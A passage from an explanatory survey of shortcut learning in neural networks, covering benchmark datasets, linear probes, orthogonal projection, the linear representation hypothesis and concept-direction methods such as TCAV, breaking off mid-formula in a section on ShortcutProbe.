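# The Linear Separability Assumption in Finding and Removing Shortcuts

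## Shortcuts, representations and linear classifiers

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in deployment, when people use the model on new data. A core feature predicts the label in both settings. Neural networks readily learn shortcuts because ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the average error on the training set. Many methods for finding or removing shortcuts assume that the network represents shortcut and core features along different directions, so that linear algebra can separate them. This is the linear separability assumption, though the phrase covers several distinct claims.

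### Two shortcuts

The standard example of a shortcut comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), where the task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right, but it would misclassify every gull pasted onto a forest.

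The other case involves chest X-rays. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on the next X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain, although 80% of those in the test set did. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. A drain means that somebody has already found the collapsed lung, so the network did worse on the untreated cases, which are life-threatening and the most important to detect.

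Newer models still have this problem. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) put a small classifier on top of a large pretrained medical image model and found that the classifier was overconfident about patients with a drain and underconfident about patients without one.

Researchers study shortcuts under many names, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that those working under different headings mostly cite only their own community. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, observe that "spurious feature" and "shortcut feature" are close to synonyms. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the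 training data but fails on data that differ systematically, whereas much other work uses the word for the feature such a rule relies on.

Geirhos and colleagues also use a toy case to show why the problem is hard. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, but shape would have fitted the training images just as well, and so would size, since the moons were smaller. The images alone don't show that shape is the intended feature. The people who set the task decide that, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that if someone wanted to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own features would be spurious. So a method for removing a shortcut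 needs something beyond labelled examples, such as annotations of the shortcut, data from several sources, or an assumption about what shortcuts look like.

### Groups and environments

Where annotations exist, researchers sort the examples into groups. A group is one combination of label and shortcut value, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Of the 4,795 training images in the bird dataset, 184 show landbirds over water and 56 show waterbirds over land, by the count in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). Groups this small barely move an average. Hence the usual yardstick is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, a ResNet-50, in the ordinary way, its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy 60.0%. (Their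 test set divides each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so that the rare groups hold enough images to measure. The average then weights each group by its share of the training set.)

Group labels take a lot of work to collect, because someone has to know what the shortcut is and record its value for each example. It takes less work to record environments, which are data sources or conditions, such as hospitals, countries or years, across which the shortcut's relation to the label may differ. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, compared with 90% of those from another. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable, even though nobody has labelled the grass. Studies that compare several environments usually call core features "invariant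 features", because their relation to the label stays the same across environments while that of other features changes. Arjovsky and colleagues add that shuffling all the data together before training, which is routine practice, destroys this information.

### The datasets

Four datasets recur in experiments on shortcuts.

Waterbirds is the set of pasted birds, with bird type as the label and background as the shortcut.

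CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is blond or dark hair, and the shortcut is gender. Sagawa and colleagues count 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. The correlation is lopsided, unlike the one in Waterbirds. About 98% of the men in the training set have dark hair, so gender almost determines hair color for them, but only about a quarter of the women are blond.

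Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from a standard collection of handwritten digits, has a label that says whether the digit is below five, and a shortcut, the colour red or green. The recipe has three steps:

- Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
- Flip that label at random in 25% of the images.
- Colour each image according to the resulting label, but with the wrong colour in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

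A classifier that recognises the digits perfectly is therefore right 75% of the time in every environment. One that uses only the colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. Because the shortcut is the better predictor in training, the dataset is a harsher test than Waterbirds, where the bird fully determines the label.

*Bias in Bios* contains 397,340 online biographies, each labelled with one of 28 occupations. The shortcut is gender, inferred from pronouns. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the biographies and removed the opening sentence of each, which names the occupation. Gender differs somewhat from a shortcut such as a lake, because the concern is that a recruiting tool should not use it at all, more than that its correlation with occupation will disappear. The technical problem is much the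 same.

Image benchmarks from this list are still in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports results on the three image sets, and *SAGE* (2026) reports results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

An obvious remedy is to clean the input. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies. This narrowed the gap between the genders in how often the classifier recognised an occupation, but did not close it, because other words also correlate with gender. Cleaning photographs would mean editing every background. Much research has therefore turned to the network's representation of the input.

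### Encoder, last layer and probe

A deep classifier consists of two parts of very unequal size. The encoder, which is nearly the whole network, turns an image or a text into a list of numbers. That list is the representation: the vector of internal activations that the network computes for an input, usually taken just before the last layer. In a ResNet-50 it has 2,048 entries. The last layer is a linear classifier. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, write the whole as f(x) = W · enc(x), where x is the input, enc the encoder and W the matrix of weights in the last layer. With only two classes, and writing z for the representation enc(x), the last layer computes a single score,

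score = w · z + b,

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and w · z means: multiply the entries pairwise and add up. A positive score gives one class, a negative score the other. The points with score zero form a flat boundary, which is a line if z has two entries and a plane if it has three. All the bending and folding happens in the encoder, and the last layer can use only what one weighted sum picks out.

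Linear classifiers can also measure what a network represents. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) freeze a network and train a separate linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a label from the representation at some layer. They compare the probe to a thermometer because it doesn't alter the network. The label can differ from the one the network was trained to predict. For example, a probe on the bird classifier could be trained to predict the background. If it succeeds on new images, the background is linearly decodable from that layer's representation.

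A probe measures how accessible information is in a layer. No layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, yet Alain and Bengio found that probes for the class label do better in deeper layers. They illustrate accessibility with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as raw code. The code contains all the information in the photograph, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. Training pushes the class label into linearly accessible form because the last layer can use no other form. Training doesn't directly push the background in the same way, so the background may end up in linear form or in some other.

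### Projecting out a direction

If a probe does find the background, its weight vector points in the direction along which the score for "water" rises fastest. Divide that vector by its own length and the result is a unit vector u. Orthogonal projection then removes from z whatever it has along u:

z′ = z − (u · z) u.

Suppose a representation has two entries, z = (2, 1), and let u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The component of z along u is u · z = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2u = (1.2, 1.6) from z leaves z′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u because u · z′ = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

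Suppose we have four images, one from each Waterbirds group, and a last layer that adds the two entries, subtracts 5, and predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive.

| Image | z | Score | z′ after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | (5, 5) | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Waterbird over land | (2, 1) | −2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Landbird over water | (3.4, 6.2) | 4.6 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Landbird over land | (0.4, 2.2) | −2.4 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

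The original last layer classifies the images by background, so it gets both rare groups wrong. After projection, the vector no longer depends on the background, and the two kinds of bird map to different points. A new last layer that uses only the sign of the first entry classifies all four groups correctly.

Ravfogel and colleagues prefer this operation to other ways of removing the component along u because z′ is the closest point to z that has no such component, so the projection changes the distances between vectors as little as possible. Projecting the representation has the same effect as preventing the last layer from putting any weight on u, because w · z′ = w′ · z, where w′ is w without its component along u. If a shortcut occupies several directions, the projection becomes z′ = (I − VVᵀ)z, where I is the identity matrix and the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span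 those directions.

The example was constructed so that the difference between waterbirds and landbirds was exactly perpendicular to u, so the projection did not change it. If the birds had differed along (1, 0) instead, the projection would have reduced a difference of length 1 to (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8. If they had differed along u itself, the projection would have removed the difference entirely.

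### What a method may set out to do

Methods differ in what they try to achieve with a representation and in what they need from it. Some only find the shortcut, which can be done with a probe or by a radiologist reviewing misclassified X-rays. This leaves the model unchanged, and someone still has to decide whether the feature is legitimate. Concept erasure edits the representation until a chosen attribute can no longer be predicted from it. The simplest version, projection, removes a direction from the representation, along with any core information in that direction. This affects every classifier later applied to the edited vectors.

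Another option is to leave the shortcut in the representation and train a predictor that does not use it. Sagawa and colleagues train the network to minimise the loss on its worst group, and Arjovsky and colleagues look for a predictor that is optimal in all environments at once. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrain only the last layer on data with balanced groups. Such a predictor may give the background no weight even though a probe can still detect it accurately.

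The distinction matters in practice because people increasingly build classifiers on large pretrained encoders that they do not retrain. Kina and Petersen point out that this rules out methods that reshape the encoder during training. People can still edit the encoder's output vectors or change the classifier on top, and linear methods take the least computation for either.

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume that the features for the main task and those for the shortcut occupy perpendicular linear subspaces. They acknowledge that a trained network may have mixed the features or dropped some of them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) bases its theory on a similar assumption, that the whole space is the sum of an invariant subspace and a spurious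 subspace perpendicular to it. Ordinary training does not enforce this structure. Bird and background might share a direction, or the network might encode the background in whether two entries of z have the same sign, which no single weighted sum can detect. The question is therefore whether linear operations can separate the core features from the shortcut in the representations that networks actually learn.

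## Five claims that "linearly separable" can mean

A researcher who calls core and shortcut features linearly separable may be making any of five claims. These are easy to confuse because all five hold in simple cases. In the statements below, y is the label, s is the shortcut and z is the representation. The mixing function is the unknown function that turns the underlying core and shortcut variables into the observed data, such as the pixels of a photograph.

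1. *The label is linearly decodable from the core features.* Some linear classifier on z predicts y from the core features alone, so it does equally well whatever the value of the shortcut.
2. *The shortcut is linearly decodable.* A linear probe on z predicts s.
3. *There is a subspace split.* The representation is a sum z = p + q. The part p lies in one linear subspace and depends only on the core features, while q lies in another and depends only on the shortcut. The two subspaces have no direction in common.
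4. *The core and shortcut parts are uncorrelated, or orthogonal.*
5. *The mixing function is linear.* Every observed number is a weighted sum of the core and shortcut variables.

"Uncorrelated" and "orthogonal" are different properties. Two parts of a representation are orthogonal if their directions are perpendicular, and uncorrelated if neither tends to rise or fall with the other. Orthogonality is a fact about the space, while correlation depends on the data. Suppose a representation has the bird in its first entry and the background in its second, each coded as +1 or −1. The directions are perpendicular, but if bird and background match in 95% of the images, and both values of each are equally common, the two entries have a correlation of 0.9.

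The two parts can also be uncorrelated when their directions are not orthogonal. Take an independent label y and shortcut s, and let z = y(1, 0) + s(0.6, 0.8). The directions meet at an angle of 53°, but z still has a subspace split. Its entries are z₁ = y + 0.6s and z₂ = 0.8s, so the weighted sum z₁ − 0.75z₂ = y recovers the label without the shortcut. Orthogonal projection along (0.6, 0.8) would also remove the shortcut, but it would remove part of the label's direction too.

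In a large representation, nearly perpendicular directions are weak evidence of anything. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites the observation that even random concepts are almost perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional representation typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Unlike the other claims, linear mixing concerns the data before any network has processed them. Waterbirds violates it because a pasted bird hides the background behind it, so the image is not the sum of a bird picture and a background picture. A linear method applied to z can still work, because an encoder can undo a nonlinear mixing function, and the method requires only that the mixing function followed by the encoder be a linear map.

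### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Finding a shortcut with a linear probe | A linearly decodable shortcut |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | A label that is linearly decodable from the core features |
| Projecting the shortcut out of the representation | A subspace split, with orthogonal subspaces if the core part is to stay unchanged |
| Estimating both subspaces jointly, as Holstege and colleagues do | A linearly decodable label and shortcut, and a split into orthogonal subspaces |
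| Linear theories of invariant learning | A linearly decodable label, a split into orthogonal subspaces, and linear mixing |

Even when there is a split, projection can leave the shortcut predictable, because the core part alone still predicts the shortcut if label and shortcut are correlated. For example, a waterbird suggests a water background. Making the background unpredictable would then require damaging the information about the bird. Linear guardedness is a weaker goal, which requires only that no linear predictor of the shortcut have a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A method can achieve this without a split, though it may degrade the core features somewhat.

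The theory in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* combines many of these claims. It assumes linear mixing and perpendicular subspaces, which it distinguishes by how they behave across environments. Its statistical analysis also assumes that the data are Gaussian and that the label is a weighted sum of the invariant part plus noise. But it doesn't assume that the parts are uncorrelated. In one of its constructions, the shortcut coordinate is the label multiplied by a number that varies between environments, plus noise, so it correlates with the label.

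### Two worked examples

Let y and s be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Here are two ways an encoder might store them. In the second, the entries are a = y and b = ys, so s = ab.

| y | s | z = 2y + s | z = (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | (−1, 1) |

If z = 2y + s, a threshold at zero recovers the label y perfectly. No single threshold recovers the shortcut s, because its values alternate along the line: +1 at 3, −1 at 1, +1 at −1, and −1 at −3. The best single threshold, for instance at 2, gets three of the four cases right. But z still contains all the information about s, since subtracting 2 from z when it is positive and adding 2 when it is negative always gives s.

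No projection can remove s here and keep y. A one-dimensional space has only two projections, the identity, which keeps the shortcut, and the zero map, which destroys the label. A nonlinear edit would work, such as replacing every positive z by 2 and every negative z by −2. Leaving z alone and putting the threshold at zero would also work, and is the kind of solution that retraining the last layer is meant to find. The mixing is linear and the two variables are uncorrelated, but a one-dimensional space can't be split into a separate subspace for each variable.

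In the second example, the label is the first entry, a, and the shortcut s is uncorrelated with both entries. Since s = ab and a² = 1, the average of a × s equals the average of b, which is zero. By the same reasoning, the average of b × s is zero. A linear probe that minimises squared error or logistic loss therefore puts no weight on either entry and predicts the same value for every input. (A line chosen by hand could cut off one corner of the square and get 75% accuracy, but minimising either loss does not produce that line.) This representation is already linearly guarded, so a linear erasure method has nothing to remove, even though multiplying the two entries recovers s.

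The next layer of a network could do this without any multiplication of separate entries. A single neuron that adds a and b and squares the result outputs 4 when s = +1 and 0 when s = −1, and a threshold at 2 then reads the shortcut perfectly. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, proved a general result of this kind. They considered two classes of points, each filling a linear subspace of dimension r, where the subspaces meet only at zero. In the example above, s = +1 puts the points on the line a = b, and s = −1 puts them on the line a = −b. A layer with random weights and squared outputs makes the two classes linearly separable with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of neurons is of the order of

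r³ log(r/δ) / sin²θ,

where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. Earlier results for random layers needed a width that grew exponentially with r. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, ReLU neurons, the usual kind in practice, needed a similar width to squaring ones. So a shortcut that no linear probe can find in one layer may be easy to find in the next, and anyone who calls a feature linearly decodable has to name the layer.

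### Does a linear last layer force features to be linear?

Because the last layer of a classifier is linear and can use only what is available in linear form, it may seem that a network that classifies well must rely on linear features.

The last layer is linear, so if the network classifies its training images correctly, some weighted sum of the entries of z separates the classes. Only this weighted sum, the class score, has to be linear. The encoder can combine bird and background in any way in producing z. It could even compute a single number, such as 2y + s, and the last layer would only need to apply a threshold at zero. The score would then be linear in z, but it would already mix core and shortcut. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds had a linear score, and its many errors on the worst group show that the score depended on background as well as bird.

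Two theorems give conditions under which training does produce linear features, and both require much more from the output than a two-way choice.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, modelled next-token prediction using hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a person is male. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model learns one vector for each possible next token. Suppose "king" and "queen" differ only in gender, as do "man" and "woman". Jiang and colleagues proved that if the model's learned odds for gender are the same in every context that leaves gender open, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", at least within a certain subspace. They also showed that gradient descent aligns these differences in a simplified version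 of the training problem, with the context vectors held fixed. The argument depends on outputs that differ in just one concept. A bird classifier has no outputs that differ only in background, because its possible answers don't include ones like "waterbird over land".

The other theorem concerns ordinary classifiers. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) assumes that every image comes from a point on a sphere whose coordinates are the underlying variables, and that the points of each class cluster around a class vector. A network that reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss then has a representation that is a linear function of those coordinates, however nonlinear the mixing function that turns them into images. The theorem also requires the class vectors to affinely span the whole space, which takes at least d + 1 classes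 for d underlying variables. Waterbirds has only two classes, but its two variables, bird and background, would require at least three.

Reizinger and colleagues also ran simulations that met their assumptions. With 5 variables and 100 classes, a linear map from the representation accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the true variables. The share fell to 82.1% with 20 variables, and to 65.5% with 5 variables whose values clustered very tightly around the class vectors. So training may stop short of the ideal solution even where the theorem applies.

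### The linear representation hypothesis

No general argument settles the matter, so experiments are needed to find out what trained networks do. Most of these experiments belong to research on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in the space of their activations. The hypothesis has roots in work on word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen". Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

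The claim that a network's features are directions has a strong version, which says that all the features the network uses are directions, and a weak version, which says that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the features they meant.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes the idea precise by writing the representation as z = Af, where f lists the strengths of M features and each column of the matrix A is the direction of one feature. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any one input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a layer represents features linearly from the claim that they can then be accessed linearly. For example, 2y + s is a linear combination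 of y and s, but no threshold on it can recover s.

Even if both statements are true, they don't imply a subspace split. The usual versions of the hypothesis allow a layer to hold far more features than it has dimensions. When it does, the features' directions can't all be linearly independent, and a shortcut's direction may be a combination of several core features' directions. In that case, projecting out the shortcut would also remove part of each of those core features.

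The weak version has plenty of support. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which linear probes found single directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and moving the activations along those directions changed the model's behaviour to match. Image classifiers are more similar to the networks in shortcut research. Reizinger and colleagues trained probes on the second-to-last layer of two networks that had learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The probes predicted most of the properties that human annotators had recorded, such as texture and shape, significantly better than chance. That is encouraging, but a probe can beat chance even when there is no split, as when a threshold on 2y + s predicts the shortcut with 75% accuracy.

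Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. This is the s = ab example in a real network, because a stone's colour is the product of two such values, whose stone it is and which colour moves next. A probe for a shortcut may fail in the same way if annotators define the shortcut differently from how the network represents it.

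Frequency seems to matter too. According to the same survey, Merullo and colleagues found that language models tend to represent a relation linearly when its terms often occur together in the training data, as countries and their capitals do, but not when they rarely do, as with companies and their chief executives. A shortcut occurs with its label very often, so models might tend to represent shortcuts linearly too, although the finding is about factual relations in language models.

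The theorems cover the last layer, where most shortcut methods work. But Lee and colleagues observe that probes and interventions on language models usually work best in the middle layers, and that the nonlinear representations found so far were most often in the last layer. They list the reason as an open problem. This pattern should worry anyone who wants to apply this literature to shortcuts.

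### Circular features

The best-known counterexamples are circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and the months likewise. They define a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle approximately meets this definition because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to two values.

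To test whether models use the circle, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this redirected the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer.

This refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction. It is much weaker evidence against the subspace split, because a circle lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, as Engels and colleagues note, and a projection can remove a plane as easily as a line. The practical danger is assuming that a feature has only one dimension. Erasing only the horizontal direction of the weekday circle would leave a good deal of information about the day in the vertical direction.

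A linear probe can also miss an attribute when a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six. But suppose a clinic sees its sickest patients on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, so the shortcut is whether the date falls on one of those days. No straight line in the plane of the circle separates those three days from the other four.

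Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the weekday circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small, at most 6.3° for clock times, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering the activation up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. The paper concludes that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous ring.

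The same experiment produced some of the clearest evidence for a nearly orthogonal split in a real network. In prompts that paired each of 22 clock times with every day of the week, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays, and the main direction for clock time met that plane at 88°. Steering the activation outside the weekday plane, along the direction from early to late, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. However, this pairing made time and day uncorrelated by design, unlike a label and its shortcut.

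In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August by half a turn on its circle of months. When they copied the internal result of "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The sum appears around layer 18, whereas the circle for the answer shows up reliably only from layers 22 to 25. So the circle exists, but the model doesn't use it for this computation, just as a classifier may ignore a background that a probe can detect.

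### Features stored by size

In a more serious counterexample, features share the same directions but differ in magnitude. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). The network had to store the whole sequence in one vector before repeating it.

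They expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. This was true in the largest networks, with 1,024 entries, where swapping subspaces between two sequences swapped the tokens 100% of the time. The same swap never worked in networks with 64 entries, although these networks repeated 97% of sequences perfectly. The smaller networks stored each token along the same direction at every position and encoded the position in the magnitude. An edit that accounted for magnitude changed the intended token 87% of the time.

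Csordás and colleagues compare these representations to onions. The output layer reads the token with the largest magnitude, the network feeds that token back in and subtracts it, and the next-largest token becomes readable. The number 2y + s is an onion with two layers, and subtracting 2 or −2 removes the outer one, y. The output layer of these networks is linear, so the networks are also a direct counterexample to the argument from the last layer. A linear probe and a nonlinear probe both failed to read the whole sequence at once. Only decoders that peeled off one token at a time succeeded.

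It is unclear how far this extends. Storing each of 30 tokens at each of nine positions as a separate direction would crowd 270 directions into 64 entries, and the networks with more entries used linear subspaces. The task also suits onions unusually well, since the network never needs to read the tokens out of order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models face similar pressure because they hold very many features in comparatively few dimensions, but they did not test this.

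### Directions that change with context

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for language models on the evidence so far, but still recommends linear methods where they work. Lee and colleagues propose giving up the general question. They would require each claim of linearity to specify the model, layer, feature, data and acceptable error, and whether it means that a linear probe can decode the feature or that the network uses it.

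The choice of data matters a surprising amount. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on Gemma 3, Google's language model, to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. On new questions, the probe scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

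The probe might have only picked up which answer the model was about to favour, so they retrained it on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts until it gave the right result on both. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The probe still worked on general science questions, but it reversed again on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. A linear direction that had separated true from false answers very well in the data used to find it pointed the wrong way on these questions a few turns later. Shortcut methods usually find their direction in the training data and apply it in deployment, where by definition something has changed.

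## Finding a shortcut as a direction in the representation

A network uses a shortcut if its output changes when the shortcut changes and everything else stays the same. Testing this directly requires edited inputs, such as the same bird on a different background. Many discovery methods instead look for a direction v in the representation z and measure how the network's score changes as z moves along v. This shows whether the network uses the shortcut only if changing the shortcut moves z along v.

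### Concept activation vectors

The best-known method of this kind comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To ask whether a classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes, an analyst would do the following:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the trained network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.
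3. Take that classifier's weight vector and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra picture, compute the sensitivity S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score h with respect to the activations. S is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move along v.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. This is the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors").

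Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. At the input to the last layer, the class score is linear, so its gradient is the same weight vector w for every picture. S therefore equals w · v for every picture, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

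Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in two widely used image classifiers. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered to the class "dumbbell".

They also ran a test with a known answer. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on data in which the captions were wrong at different rates. Accuracy on pictures without captions then showed how much each network had relied on the caption. For cucumbers, this reliance varied between networks, and the TCAV scores varied with it. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture, even the one trained on captions that were always right and so offered a perfectly predictive shortcut. The test also covered saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a prediction. Fifty people used these maps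 to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The method assumes that the concept is linearly decodable and that someone already suspects it of being a shortcut. The second assumption restricts the method's use in medicine. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reviews evidence that networks exploit imaging cues that people cannot see, and people cannot collect example images of a cue they have not noticed.

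### The probe's direction can be the wrong one

There is also a problem with step 3. Suppose a representation has two entries,

z₁ = s + n and z₂ = n,

where s is the shortcut and n is something unrelated, such as the brightness of the photograph. The best linear probe for s computes z₁ − z₂, which equals s exactly. It puts weight on z₂, which contains no information about s by itself, because subtracting z₂ cancels the n in z₁. But when the shortcut changes, only z₁ changes. The direction that reads the shortcut is (1, −1), and the direction along which the shortcut moves the representation is (1, 0).

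Projecting out the probe's direction therefore fails to remove the shortcut. With u = (1, −1)/√2, the component u · z is s/√2, and

z′ = z − (u · z)u = (s/2 + n, s/2 + n).

Both entries are now half of s + 2n, which still depends on s. If s and n are independent and each is +1 or −1, s + 2n is the earlier example 2y + s with n in place of y, so a nonlinear classifier can recover s exactly. Projecting out (1, 0) instead leaves (0, n), which contains no information about s.

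A classifier's sensitivity along (1, −1) is misleading in the same way. It is 1 − 1 = 0 for a classifier with the score z₁ + z₂ = s + 2n, which uses the shortcut, and nonzero for a classifier with the score z₂, which ignores it.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) calls the probe's weights a "filter" and proposes using a "pattern" instead. The pattern is the covariance of each entry of z with the concept, divided by the concept's variance. For a concept that is either present or absent, it points from the mean representation without the concept to the mean with it. In the example, this gives (1, 0). The examples with and without the concept must be otherwise alike, because if most of the pictures with water also show waterbirds, the difference between the means will also reflect the bird.

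To compare the filter and the pattern, they needed to know the true direction, so they inserted artificial concepts into images and measured how each image's representation moved. One concept was a timestamp added to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset. The pattern was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and on all three of their controlled datasets. The filter was better at detecting whether the concept was present, which is what a probe is trained to do.

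The difference mattered when they tried to correct the networks. They fine-tuned each one with a penalty on (∇h · v)², so that its score would stop depending on the concept. Before correction, VGG16 placed 62% of its relevance (a measure of how much each pixel contributes to the output) on the timestamp. Penalising the pattern reduced this to 26%, while the best of four filters reduced it only to 54%. The results for ResNet-18, a smaller network, were mixed. Penalising the pattern raised accuracy on images with a timestamp from 54% to 73%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%.

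Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found a similar gap on a harder version of Waterbirds, in which the background matched the bird in all 2,066 training images. They estimated the background's direction from 64 other birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds, and trained a classifier on a frozen encoder with a penalty for depending on that direction. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the direction was the difference of means and about 80% when it was the weights of a logistic probe fitted to the same images.

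### ShortcutProbe

Concept activation vectors need a named concept. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, use the model's mistakes instead. If a model answers "waterbird" for both a gull and a sparrow, the two representations may share something, perhaps a lake, that produces the answer. Zheng and colleagues look for it in a subspace spanned by K learned base vectors, which all classes share. If the representation has D entries and the base vectors are the columns of a D × K matrix A, the part of z in this subspace is

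p = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz,

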